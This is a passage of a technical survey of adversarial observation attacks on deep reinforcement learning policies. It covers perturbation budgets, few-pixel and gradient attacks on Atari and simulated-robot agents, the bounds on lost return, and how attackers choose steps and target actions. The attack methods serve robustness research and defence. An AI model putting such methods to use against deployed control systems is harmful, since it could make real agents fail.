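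The rounding argument assumes that the clean value is a whole level. Shrinking a frame to 84 × 84 pixels can produce fractional values, such as 100.4 on the scale from 0 to 255, if the software doesn't round them. Adding 0.255, about a quarter of a level, would move this value to 100.655, which rounds to 101 instead of 100. If the fractional parts were evenly spread, about a quarter of the pixel values would round to a different level.

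Zhang and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 for Atari, the smallest that allows an 8-bit pixel to change by one level. Their ten-step PGD attack reduced an ordinary DQN's average score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. However, PGD can produce pixel values between levels, so an attacker who could supply only 8-bit images would have to round the perturbation and test it again.

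### Attacks on a few pixels

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) changed between one and ten pixels, setting each to an integer grey level from 0 to 255. Their attacker didn't know the network's weights but could submit observations and read the action probabilities. It searched for pixel positions and grey levels that made another action more probable than the original one.

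There are about 1.8 million ways to choose the position and brightness of a single changed pixel in an 84 × 84 frame, and the attacker tried at most 400 per frame. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a small set of candidates, combines them and makes random changes. The search stopped as soon as the most probable action changed.

The experiment covered Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. The policies came from a public collection and had trained for 40 million steps with DQN or a policy-gradient method (PPO, A2C or ACKTR). Qu and colleagues repeated each test 30 times. When they compared attacks on different numbers of pixels, they attacked only the frames on which the policy was more certain than average.

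In Breakout, changing one pixel reduced the score by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN policy's score from 10,000 to 0. In most of the games, changing four or fewer pixels made the policies fail almost completely.

Switching four pixels from black to white has an ℓ1 size of 4, or 16 if the change appears in all four stacked frames. Both are below the 28.2 that Huang and colleagues allowed at ε = 0.001. The same change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, which is 255 times the limit Zhang and colleagues used. A policy could therefore resist every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most one grey level and still fail when a single pixel turns white.

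Qu and colleagues call their attacks practically imperceptible, whereas Huang and colleagues recommend ℓ1 attacks when the change doesn't need to be imperceptible. A white pixel on Breakout's black background is visible to someone looking for it, but an observer might dismiss it as a display fault.

### Does a norm measure visibility?

Small ℓ∞ perturbations are hard to see, but large ones can be too. In the table above, moving a small white square by one pixel has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, yet a person might not notice it.

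LPIPS is a measure of perceptual distance between images that is meant to agree better with human judgement. It passes both images through a network trained on another visual task and records the activations at several layers. It then normalises and weights these activations, averages their squared differences over the image and sums the results across layers. A distance of zero means the activations are the same.

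Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, used LPIPS to compare Carlini–Wagner perturbations with simple image changes in five Atari games. The table gives the LPIPS distance for three of the games, with the impact in brackets. An impact of 1 means that the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
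| Carlini–Wagner | 0.066 (0.98) | 0.262 (0.45) | 0.613 (0.995) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.031 (0.97) | 0.011 (0.91) | 0.219 (1.00) |
| Blur | 0.167 (0.98) | 0.071 (0.64) | 0.035 (1.00) |
| Change of perspective | 0.040 (0.998) | 0.012 (0.87) | 0.014 (0.996) |

In Pong, blurring the image did as much damage as the Carlini–Wagner attack, with about a seventeenth of the attack's LPIPS distance. Blur in BankHeist and TimePilot and compression artefacts in TimePilot were exceptions, with larger distances than the attack. The comparison also depends on the size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation, since a smaller one would normally have a smaller LPIPS distance.

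LPIPS isn't a direct measure of visibility either. Korkmaz describes all of these image changes as visually imperceptible but did not test this with human viewers. In Pong, the brightness and contrast change multiplied each grey level by 1.7 and added 40, which turns a mid-grey of 100 into a light grey of 210. Most people would see that difference, yet the change's LPIPS distance was only about a third of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation's. LPIPS seems to give more weight to changes in shape and texture than to a uniform change in brightness. Still, the results show that a norm and a perceptual measure rank changes differently, so a small ε covers only some of the changes a person might overlook.

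### Budgets for robot sensor readings

Zhang and colleagues applied an ℓ∞ budget to the normalised observations of simulated robots. The budget was 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, 0.2 for Ant, 0.3 for Inverted Pendulum and 1.5 for Reacher, a robot arm.

A common way to normalise an observation is to subtract each entry's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.075 then allows an error of 7.5% of a standard deviation in every entry. If Hopper's torso angle has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians and a joint velocity has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, the adversary can change the angle by 0.00375 radians and the velocity by 0.15 radians per second.

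These budgets can't be compared with pixel budgets. A budget of 0.075 would be about 19 grey levels in pixels, but in a robot's observation its meaning depends on how much each reading normally varies. The number of entries also matters, because a perturbation of Hopper's 11 numbers can combine only 11 small effects. Under the linear approximation, the best ℓ∞ perturbation for Hopper therefore reduces a margin by at most 3.3 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. For an Atari observation, the limit is 168 times.

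Visibility is also the wrong standard for sensor readings, since nobody views them as an image. Zhang and colleagues suggest basing the permitted changes on the task, for example on the known measurement error of the sensors. A budget chosen without such a basis can be too large to be useful. If Reacher's budget of 1.5 were in standard deviations and an entry were normally distributed, the adversary could replace the entry with its mean about 87% of the time. The entry would then give the policy almost no information, and even a well-designed policy might fail. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn and weak ones do little to make the policy robust.

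Even after normalisation, using a single ε assumes that every reading is equally important to the policy. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested this in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* by adding a constant to one number at a time in a Hopper PPO policy's observations. The average reward without noise was 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angular velocity reduced it to 415, but adding 0.4 to the torso's angle barely changed it (3,584), even though the angle determines when an episode ends.

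Chen and colleagues propose setting a separate budget for each reading in the observation at each step. The experimenter chooses how much discounted return the policy may lose. Their method uses the advantage to estimate how quickly the expected return falls as each reading changes, and gives smaller budgets to the readings that affect it most. In 48 tests on three simulated robots, the largest loss under four attacks stayed within the chosen limit 77% of the time. It was at most 25% over the limit in 85% of the tests, but one Hopper policy lost 128 when the limit was 40. Because the method adjusts the budgets to the policy, two policies may lose similar amounts of return even if one is far more robust, so comparing their robustness would require comparing their budgets.

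### Budgets in recent work

The ℓ∞ norm remains common in 2026. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) uses it to limit changes to the observations of systems that learn to predict how their environment behaves. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the budgets that earlier papers chose separately for each simulated robot, so that its results are comparable with theirs. Chen and colleagues instead used the same four ℓ∞ budgets, from 0.05 to 0.2, for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack at 0.2 reduced an ordinary PPO policy's discounted return from 422 to 22, while random noise with the same limit reduced it to 322.

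*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested smaller budgets of 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 on a lunar lander that observes 8 numbers and a driving task that observes 25. It used ℓ∞ for policies that choose from a list of actions and ℓ2 for those with continuous actions, with the same values of ε for both. In the driving task, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 lets the adversary change all 25 numbers by 0.05, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 allows only 0.01 each if it changes them equally. By Huang and colleagues' rule, the matching ℓ2 budget would have been 0.25. The undefended continuous driving policy lost no return under attack, but its adversary was limited to much smaller perturbations than the one attacking the DQN policy.

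## How a changed action lowers the return

A perturbation reduces the return only by changing the policy's actions. The return lost from a changed action depends on the value of the original action and on which states follow. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that sums these losses exactly. They used it to analyse how training updates change a policy, but it holds for any two policies in the same environment, including a clean policy and the same policy under perturbation.

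### The performance-difference identity

Let V and Q be the value functions of the clean policy when there is no adversary. Under perturbation, the episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and the policy takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …. The expected loss of return is

loss = E[ Σ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where the sum runs over all steps and E is the average over perturbed episodes. The derivation takes three steps:

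1. Write V(s₀) as the sum of γᵗ(V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)) along the perturbed episode. Every later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(s₀) remains.
2. Subtract the return of the perturbed episode, Σ γᵗrₜ. Each term becomes γᵗ(V(sₜ) − rₜ − γV(sₜ₊₁)).
3. Average over the possible next states. The average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) is Q(sₜ, aₜ).

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, express the loss of return as the average loss per step, weighted toward earlier steps, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the loss of return is therefore 100 times this average.

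For a deterministic policy, V(s) − Q(s, a) is the action gap, which is zero whenever the action stays the same. For a policy that samples its actions, the expected loss of return from one perturbed step is Σ (π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)) Q(s, a), where ŝ is the perturbed observation. In the simplified Pong game from the first section, the policy moves up with probability 0.9, and the gap in Q between the two actions is 1.62. A perturbation that lowers this probability to 0.5 lowers the expected return by 0.4 × 1.62 = 0.648.

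A changed action can also raise the return. If the clean policy chooses a poor action in some state, a perturbation may happen to push it towards a better one.

### Drift into other states

Q(s, a) accounts for all the later effects of a wrong action, provided that the policy then goes back to its clean behaviour. If the adversary keeps perturbing the observations, the episode can reach states that the clean policy would have avoided, where another wrong action may reduce the return much more.

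Suppose the ball in Pong will arrive in ten steps and the paddle needs five moves to meet it. The clean policy moves for five steps and then waits. An adversary instead makes the policy keep the paddle still at every step. The first five changes don't lower the return, because the paddle could still reach the ball in time. After the sixth, the paddle has four steps left but needs five moves, so the point is lost instead of won and the undiscounted return falls by 2. The last four changes don't lower the return any further, because the point is already lost.

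Estimating this loss from the states of a clean episode would give zero, because staying put is harmless in the first five of those states and is the correct action in the last five.

Drift in the visited states matters less when a perturbation only slightly changes the action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues note that averaging the loss in value from each action change over the clean policy's states gives the correct change in return to first order, and they bound the remaining error. A perturbation that switches a DQN's action changes the probabilities by a large amount, so the experimenter has to run the perturbed policy to measure the loss of return.

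### A few costly actions can account for most of the loss

In an undiscounted episode of 100 steps, suppose a wrong action lowers the return by 0.01 at 90 of the steps and by 1 at the other ten. This example assumes for now that a wrong action doesn't change which states come next. *Performance Difference Lemma*, a short note, gives the lemma's form for episodes of fixed length, in which the loss of return is the sum of the expected losses at each step.

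| Actions changed | Loss of return |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 10.9 |
| The ten costly ones | 10 |
| The 90 cheap ones | 0.9 |
| Ten at random | 1.09 on average |

An adversary who changes only the ten actions that most affect the return causes 92% of the possible loss, and changing the other 90 accounts for the remaining 8%. The share of actions changed is therefore a poor measure of how much an attack lowers the return.

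A changed action can plausibly lower the return much more in some states than in others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, where losing nearly all the information in its observation makes it almost impossible for an agent to cross. The agent can recover from the same loss where many nearby states have similar futures.

Attacks on simulated robots also show that a large change in action doesn't necessarily lower the return much. Zhang and colleagues compared an attack that changes a PPO policy's action distribution as much as possible with one that looks for the action with the lowest value. For the second attack, they trained a separate network to estimate the policy's Q-values. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes.

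| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Lowest estimated Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, perturbations chosen to change the action most did about as much harm as random noise, while those chosen to give a low Q-value removed 80% of the reward. The two attacks were almost equally harmful on Humanoid. The comparison somewhat favours the Q-value attack, because Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of the Q-network and kept the most damaging one.

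### Score margins and action gaps

If a DQN's value estimates are accurate, an action with a small score margin also has a small action gap, so the actions that are easiest to change can be the least harmful to change.

Suppose that the scores in the 100-step example are exact and that every margin shrinks by 50 per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation. The boundary distance is then 0.01/50 = 0.0002 at the 90 steps where a changed action lowers the return by 0.01, and 1/50 = 0.02 at the 10 steps where it lowers the return by 1. With a budget of one grey level, or 0.0039, the adversary can change the action at all of those 90 steps but at none of the other 10. It changes 90% of the policy's actions and reduces the return by only 0.9.

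If the scores are exact and no margin shrinks faster than G per unit of perturbation, no adversary with budget ε can induce an action with a gap above εG. By the identity, the total loss is then at most εG/(1 − γ) with discounting, or εG times the number of steps without it. In the example, εG is about 0.2.

Real DQNs can lose far more return, as the Pong policy that Zhang and colleagues attacked did under a perturbation of one grey level. Three explanations can reconcile such results with the argument above, and more than one may apply to the same policy.

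Steeper gradients increase the loss. If the margins in the example shrink at a rate of 300 instead of 50, the boundary distance of the high-loss actions falls to 0.0033. A perturbation of one grey level can then change all 100 actions, and the loss is 10.9. A rate of 300 requires an average absolute gradient of only about 0.011 across a whole Atari observation.

If each Q-value may be wrong by up to e, the true gap between two actions can exceed the margin between their scores by up to 2e. For instance, actions with true values of 1 and 0 might have scores of 0.505 and 0.495, which gives a margin of only 0.01 when the true gap is 1. The errors may be largest in states that were rare in training, and drift can take the policy into those states. Kakade and Langford describe a similar mismatch, in which a policy appears to have little room for improvement in the states it usually visits but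 could still gain large advantages in others.

A loss of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 undiscounted steps, as much as the ten high-loss actions together. Action changes that each lose little can also lead to a state where much more is lost, as in the Pong example with the late paddle.

An experimenter with a simulator can find out which explanation applies. They return to a state from the attacked episode, force one of the two actions, follow the clean policy from there and average the return over several runs, then repeat this for the other action. The difference between the two averages estimates the true gap, which they can compare with the score margin and the boundary distance. Kakade and Langford estimate Q-values similarly, by choosing a random action in a sampled state and then continuing with the current policy.

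### Why logits are not values

The argument that small margins imply small gaps in action value doesn't apply to the logits of a policy trained with a method such as A3C or PPO. If one action is better than the other by 0.01, the best policy takes it every time, just as it would if the difference were 1. Training only for higher return therefore keeps widening the logit margin in both cases.

How wide a state's margin becomes during training depends partly on how often the policy visits that state, because the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, weights each state by how often it occurs. Suppose that each state has its own logits and two equally likely actions. If the two actions differ in value by 0.01 in one state and by 1 in another, the gradient for the logits is equally large in both states when the policy visits the first 100 times as often.

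Kakade and Langford give an extreme example in a task with two states, i and j. Their policy initially spent 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. As it learned to stay in i, the probability of being in j fell as low as 10⁻⁷. Learning in j almost stopped, and the average reward stayed flat for a long time.

A rare state can therefore keep a small logit margin even though the choice of action there matters a lot, which makes it easy and worthwhile to attack. The effect is less direct in a neural network because states share weights, so training in one state also changes the logits in others. Still, a small logit margin is weak evidence about the size of the action gap, so an adversary needs a separate estimate of Q to find the actions that greatly lower the return.

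The value estimate V that A3C and PPO learn doesn't reliably show an attacker which perturbation will lower the return. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that searches for the perturbed observation with the lowest V. Such an observation looks like a bad situation, but the action the policy takes in response may still be good in the true state. The attack reduced the Walker2d policy's reward only from 4,620 to 4,589 and did not reduce the Humanoid policy's reward.

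### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Zhang and colleagues call their model of perturbed observations, described in the first section, a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends the ordinary definition with a set B(s) of permitted observations for each state s. They assume the adversary's choice depends only on the current true state.

For a fixed policy π, let Ṽ(s) be the return from s under the worst adversary. It satisfies

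Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

where p gives the probability of each next state and R the reward.

The right-hand side is a Bellman operator, a rule that turns one table of values into another. Zhang and colleagues prove that each application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. Repeated application therefore converges to Ṽ from any starting values.

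The right side of the equation uses Ṽ, whereas an adversary that looked only one step ahead would use the clean value V. In the Pong example, a one-step adversary would have no reason to hold the paddle still during the first five steps, because none of those changes lowers the return if the policy plays normally afterward. The worst adversary accounts for its own later perturbations, so it can use the early steps to set up a later loss.

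Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the attacker's problem as its own Markov decision process. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the policy, and its reward can be the negative of the policy's reward. Russo and Proutiere call earlier gradient attacks a first-order approximation of the optimal attack, because these attacks use the unperturbed policy or its Q-values and do not optimise over whole episodes.

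An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, so the adversary gains nothing by randomly choosing which observations to show the agent. Finding the adversary's exact optimal policy requires a table of all states, which is impossible for Atari games, so experimenters train a second network as the adversary.

### A task in which the normally optimal policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with an example that has three states in a ring and a discount factor of 0.99. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next one. It receives a reward of 1 for moving out of S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

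| Policy | Return from S₁, S₂, S₃ without an adversary | Return under the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The first policy is optimal without an adversary. When the true state is S₁, the adversary shows S₂, so the policy stays and earns nothing. When the true state is S₂ or S₃, the adversary shows S₁, so the policy moves on and again earns nothing.

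The Bellman operator shows how the loss builds up. The clean value is 100 in every state, and each application multiplies it by 0.99, giving 99, then 98.01, and about 37 after 100 applications, which correspond to 100 steps of attack. The identity gives the same final loss of 100. Each wrong action lowers the return by only 1, because the policy misses one reward and could still earn 99 afterwards, but the discounted losses 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 100.

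Of the eight deterministic policies in this task, six stay in some states and move in others, and the adversary can reduce the return of all six to zero. The other two, "always stay" and "always move", each do worse than the random policy from at least one state: "always stay" earns nothing from S₁, and "always move" earns about 33 from each state. Randomising can therefore help against an adversary, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process some deterministic policy is always at least as good. Staying with probability 0.8 in every state does better than choosing with equal probabilities, earning about 59, 61 and 60 from the three states.

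The example also shows that there may be no optimal policy, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy from every state. To match the return of 100 that "always stay" gets from S₂ and S₃, a policy would have to stay in those states whatever the adversary showed it, including S₁. But a policy that stays when it sees S₁ gets a return of 0 from S₁ if the adversary leaves the observation unchanged, while the random policy gets 50 from there.

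This result applies to stationary policies, which use only the current observation. Memory can change the outcome. If every episode starts in S₁, a policy that counts its own steps can move once and then stay forever, earning 100 whatever the adversary shows.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a grid with one target and several traps. The adversary can report a position one cell away from the true one, and this repeatedly sends a policy that is optimal when observations are accurate into a trap. The policy is a table, so errors in a neural network can't explain the failure. They also computed a policy that uses the history of the episode and withstands the same adversary. But for Atari, they consider the network the more likely source of weakness.

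The ring is an extreme case because the adversary can make any state look like any other. The random policy is safe there only because it ignores its observations, and it earns only half of the clean return. With a budget of one grey level, most game states remain distinguishable, so a policy can respond differently to different situations and still be safe, as long as it acts the same way on every observation within the budget of a given state.

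### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the worst adversary can take. It depends on the total variation distance D between the policy's action probabilities before and after perturbation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. With two actions, D is simply the amount of probability that moves from one to the other. Taking the largest D over all states and permitted observations, their bound is

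loss ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × D × the largest absolute reward.

At γ = 0.99, the constant in front of D is 19,802 times the largest reward. Every discounted return lies between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so the loss cannot exceed 200 times the largest reward, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. For a robot policy with one Gaussian action of fixed spread, D stays that small only if no perturbation moves the mean by more than about 0.025 standard deviations.

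The bound is not useful for a DQN. The policy is deterministic, so D is 1 if any permitted perturbation changes an action in any state, and 0 otherwise. When D is 1, the bound is about 100 times the largest possible loss, and when D is 0, no action changes, so there is no loss. Zhang and colleagues could not certify any action of their ordinary DQNs on four Atari games against perturbations of one grey level. They therefore could not show that D was 0, although this doesn't prove that every action can be changed.

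The large constant is partly unavoidable. Suppose a task has two actions, a safe one that gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, and one that drops the agent through a trapdoor and gives −1 at that step and every later one. A clean policy that always takes the safe action has a return of 100. If a perturbation gives the trapdoor action a probability of 1% at each step, the expected return falls to −0.5. Any bound based only on D, γ and the largest reward has to allow for such a task.

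The trapdoor example also shows a small error in the constant. The proof uses a theorem by Achiam and colleagues but omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. Restoring it makes the constant 2/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 at γ = 0.99, where the correction makes almost no difference. The correction matters more at γ = 0.5, where a 1% chance of the trapdoor lowers the return by 0.079. That loss exceeds the published bound of 0.06 but is within the corrected bound of 0.08.

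Knowing more about the task gives a tighter bound. Russo and Proutiere's version uses the largest absolute value of V as well as the largest reward. If rewards are at most 1 and all state values are between −10 and 10, their constant at γ = 0.99 is 2,180 instead of 20,000, and the bound is informative up to a D of about 0.05. They also show that D is at most Lε if the policy's action probabilities change at a rate of at most L as the observation changes. This is a reason to train smoother policies. Zhang and colleagues also turned their own bound into a training penalty.

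The identity gives a bound in terms of the action gaps. If Δ is the largest difference between the Q-values of any two actions in the same state, each step adds at most DΔ to the loss, so the total loss is at most DΔ/(1 − γ). In the three-state ring, D and Δ are both 1 for the normally optimal policy. The bound is therefore 100, which equals the policy's actual loss, whereas the formula based on rewards gives 19,802. However, Δ must cover every state that the adversary can bring about, including states that never occur when the policy runs undisturbed.

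## Choosing which steps to perturb and which action to induce

An adversary that perturbs only some steps of an episode has to choose which steps to perturb and which action to induce at each one. Since a few actions can account for most of the lost return, perturbing well-chosen steps can reduce the return nearly as much as perturbing all of them, and it is harder to detect.

### Timing by the value estimate

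Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested three schedules of FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.001 on an A3C policy for Pong.

- Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the nine in between unchanged did little.
- Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame.
- Perturbing a frame only when the policy's value estimate V for the clean frame was above 1.4 was very effective.

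Reusing perturbations avoids nine-tenths of the gradient calculations but still changes every frame. Timing perturbations by value changes far fewer frames. It did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, despite using slightly fewer perturbations per episode (about 120, compared with about 125).

Timing may be only part of the explanation. High-value frames probably come in runs, so the value rule would have changed several actions in a row, while the fixed schedule left the policy nine frames to recover from each mistake. Perturbing randomly placed runs of the same length would separate the effect of timing from the effect of consecutive changes. The test also covered only one game.

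The value estimate is a rough guide because it measures how well the policy is doing, not how much the next action matters. In the simplified Pong game from the first section, suppose the ball has passed the opponent and the policy will win the point two steps later. Every action has a Q-value of 0.81, so V is 0.81 and a wrong action loses nothing. When the ball is close to the policy's own paddle, V is only 0.648, but a wrong action loses 1.62. An attack that perturbs only steps where V exceeds a threshold between these values would perturb the first step, where it has no effect on the return, and skip the second.

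### Timing by the policy's preference

Lin and colleagues first state the timing problem exactly. For each of the L steps in an episode, the adversary chooses whether to perturb and by how much. It tries to minimise the return while perturbing at most a fixed number of steps. There are 2^L ways to choose the steps, and each perturbation can change every later observation, so they used a simpler rule based on how strongly the policy prefers one action:

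c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

The adversary perturbs the observation whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1. In the simplified Pong game, Q-values of 0.81 and −0.81 give probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, so c is 0.67. When the ball is far away and the Q-values are equal, c is zero. In Lin and colleagues' own Pong example, a perturbation at step 84, when the policy gave moving up a high probability, made the agent move down and miss the ball. A perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the reward.

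They tested the rule on DQN and A3C policies for Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, and varied β to change the share of steps perturbed. On average, perturbing 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as perturbing all of them.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in perturbed steps came from good timing. An attack may not need to perturb every step to bring a score down to its minimum, in which case perturbing a random 25% of the steps might also do considerable damage. Lin and colleagues did not report a test with randomly chosen steps.

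The preference rule can also rank states in the wrong order. Suppose a DQN has six actions. In one state, five have a Q-value of 1 and the sixth has −1, so the worst action loses 2. In another, one action has a Q-value of 1 and the other five have 0, so the worst action loses 1. The rule gives c = 0.17 for the first state and 0.22 for the second, because the softmax divides the probability among the five good actions in the first state. Subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest gives 2 and 1, which is the right order if the estimates are accurate.

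For an A3C policy, c has no direct link to reward at all, because it comes from logits rather than value estimates.

### Which action to induce

The simplest aim is to make the policy choose any action other than the original, but the new action may have the same effect on the game. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three different effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing.

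Huang and colleagues used FGSM to lower the probability of the policy's top action, without choosing which action would replace it. Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method to induce the action that the policy originally preferred least. According to Russo and Proutiere, the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) raises the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value.

The last two targets are the same for a DQN because the softmax preserves the order of the Q-values. They can differ for a policy that outputs logits. Its least probable action may be rarely useful but do little harm, while a more probable action would lose the point.

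The perturbation may also be too small to induce the worst action. In the four-number example from the second section, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 can induce action C, which is 0.25 away, but not action B, which is 0.4 away. Suppose B would cause a loss of 1 and C a loss of 0.1. An attack aimed at B changes the first number by the full 0.3 but fails to change the action, so it causes no loss. An attack that accepts either action can induce C and cause a loss of 0.1.

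This may explain a result in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which tested attacks on DQN policies for seven Atari games with ℓ∞ budgets of about a quarter of a grey level or less. In six of the games, aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value did less damage than lowering the probability of the top action. In Pong, for example, the policy's average score was 14 under the first attack and −10 under the second. Road Runner was the exception, with scores of 5,765 and 17,012, although the first varied widely between episodes. An adversary can avoid the problem by finding out which actions it can induce within the budget and choosing the one with the lowest Q-value.

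An adversary may also want to bring about a particular state rather than a low reward. Lin and colleagues combined a model that predicts future frames with a planner that searches for a sequence of actions leading to that state. In three of their five games, they lured policies to a chosen state up to 40 steps ahead in more than 70% of attempts.

### Continuous actions: following a critic

When actions are continuous, as in robot control, the adversary cannot list them all and pick the worst. It can instead use a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a) for any action a, and change the observation so that the policy chooses an action with a lower estimated value. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a training method for continuous actions, already produces a critic alongside the policy.

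The attack starts at the true observation s and takes several steps. With an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

x ← x − η sign(∇ₓ Q(s, π(x))),

where x is the perturbed observation, π(x) is the action the policy takes in response and η is the step size. The true state s stays fixed inside Q, because the robot is still in that state whatever the policy observes. The gradient combines two rates of change: how the estimated value changes with the action, and how the action changes with the observation.

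Zhang and colleagues point out that Pattanaik and colleagues instead used the gradient of Q(x, π(x)), which replaces the true state with the perturbed one. This adds a term to the gradient, the rate at which the value changes with the state itself, so the search can go wrong in the same way as the attack on V in the previous section.

Suppose a robot leans by an amount s and should push back by the same amount, but its policy pushes back by only 0.8s. Let Q(s, a) = −5s − (a − s)², so that leaning and pushing by the wrong amount both lower the value. The true lean is 1, and the adversary can change the observed lean by 0.2.

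| Gradient | Observed lean | Push | Q in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0.80 | −5.04 |
| Of Q(x, π(x)) | 1.2 | 0.96 | −5.002 |
| Of Q(s, π(x)), the corrected form | 0.8 | 0.64 | −5.13 |

The uncorrected gradient increases the observed lean, because a larger lean has a lower value. The policy then pushes harder and does better than without the attack. The corrected gradient makes the lean look smaller, so the policy pushes even less.

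Pattanaik and colleagues partly guarded against this error by trying random points along the gradient's direction and keeping the one with the lowest Q(s, π(x)). But in this example, every permitted point in that direction improves the push. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

Even in the corrected attack, the gradient points in an unhelpful direction if the critic's estimates are poor or change erratically with the action. PPO doesn't train a Q-network, and its estimate of V is a poor substitute, as the previous section explained. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed two attacks that don't need the critic from training.

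### The largest change in action

Their maximal-action-difference attack ignores reward and searches for the permitted observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most, measured by the KL divergence.

The gradient of this divergence is zero at the clean observation, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The noise moves the search off the starting point, and the search can then follow the gradient.

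The attack is easy to run because it requires only the policy, but the damage depends on whether a large change in action also lowers the reward. In the 2020 experiments described in the previous section, the attack reduced a Walker2d policy's reward by only 3%. In a later test with the same budget, Zhang and colleagues found a loss of 36%, from 4,472 to 2,869. A small loss under this attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust.

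### Learning a critic for the attack

The robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic after the policy is finished. Sarsa is an established method for learning Q-values, named after the data it uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. The attacker runs the fixed policy, records these five items at every step and trains a network to minimise

[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]².

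For instance, if a step earns a reward of 1, the estimated value of the next state and action is 50, and γ is 0.99, the target for the current estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. Training moves the current estimate towards that target.

This data contains little information about actions that the policy seldom takes, so the network can fit the recorded values well and still have steep, meaningless slopes between nearby actions. Because the attack depends on those slopes, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the largest squared change in Q(s, a) when the action moves within a small range. The range grows from zero during training, perhaps to 0.05 in each component for actions scaled from 0 to 1. The penalty smooths out small irregularities, so the remaining slope is more likely to reflect a real difference in value. The attack then uses this critic in the corrected gradient steps above.

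Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with and without the penalty. The first three policies in the table used PPO and the fourth used DDPG.

| Policy | No attack | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 716 | 1,036 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 |

In Inverted Pendulum, where the policy balances a pole, the attack without the penalty did not reduce the policy's reward. Anyone who tested only this version would have concluded that the policy was completely robust to the attack. The penalty did not help on Humanoid, so both versions are worth trying.

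A combination of the two attacks searches for an observation that both lowers the estimated Q-value and changes the action. It reduced the reward more than robust Sarsa alone on Hopper (734) and Humanoid (884), but not on Walker2d (927).

### Why step-by-step choices fall short

An adversary that uses clean Q-values at every step ignores its own later perturbations, as in the Pong example with the late paddle. It can therefore pick the less harmful of two actions.

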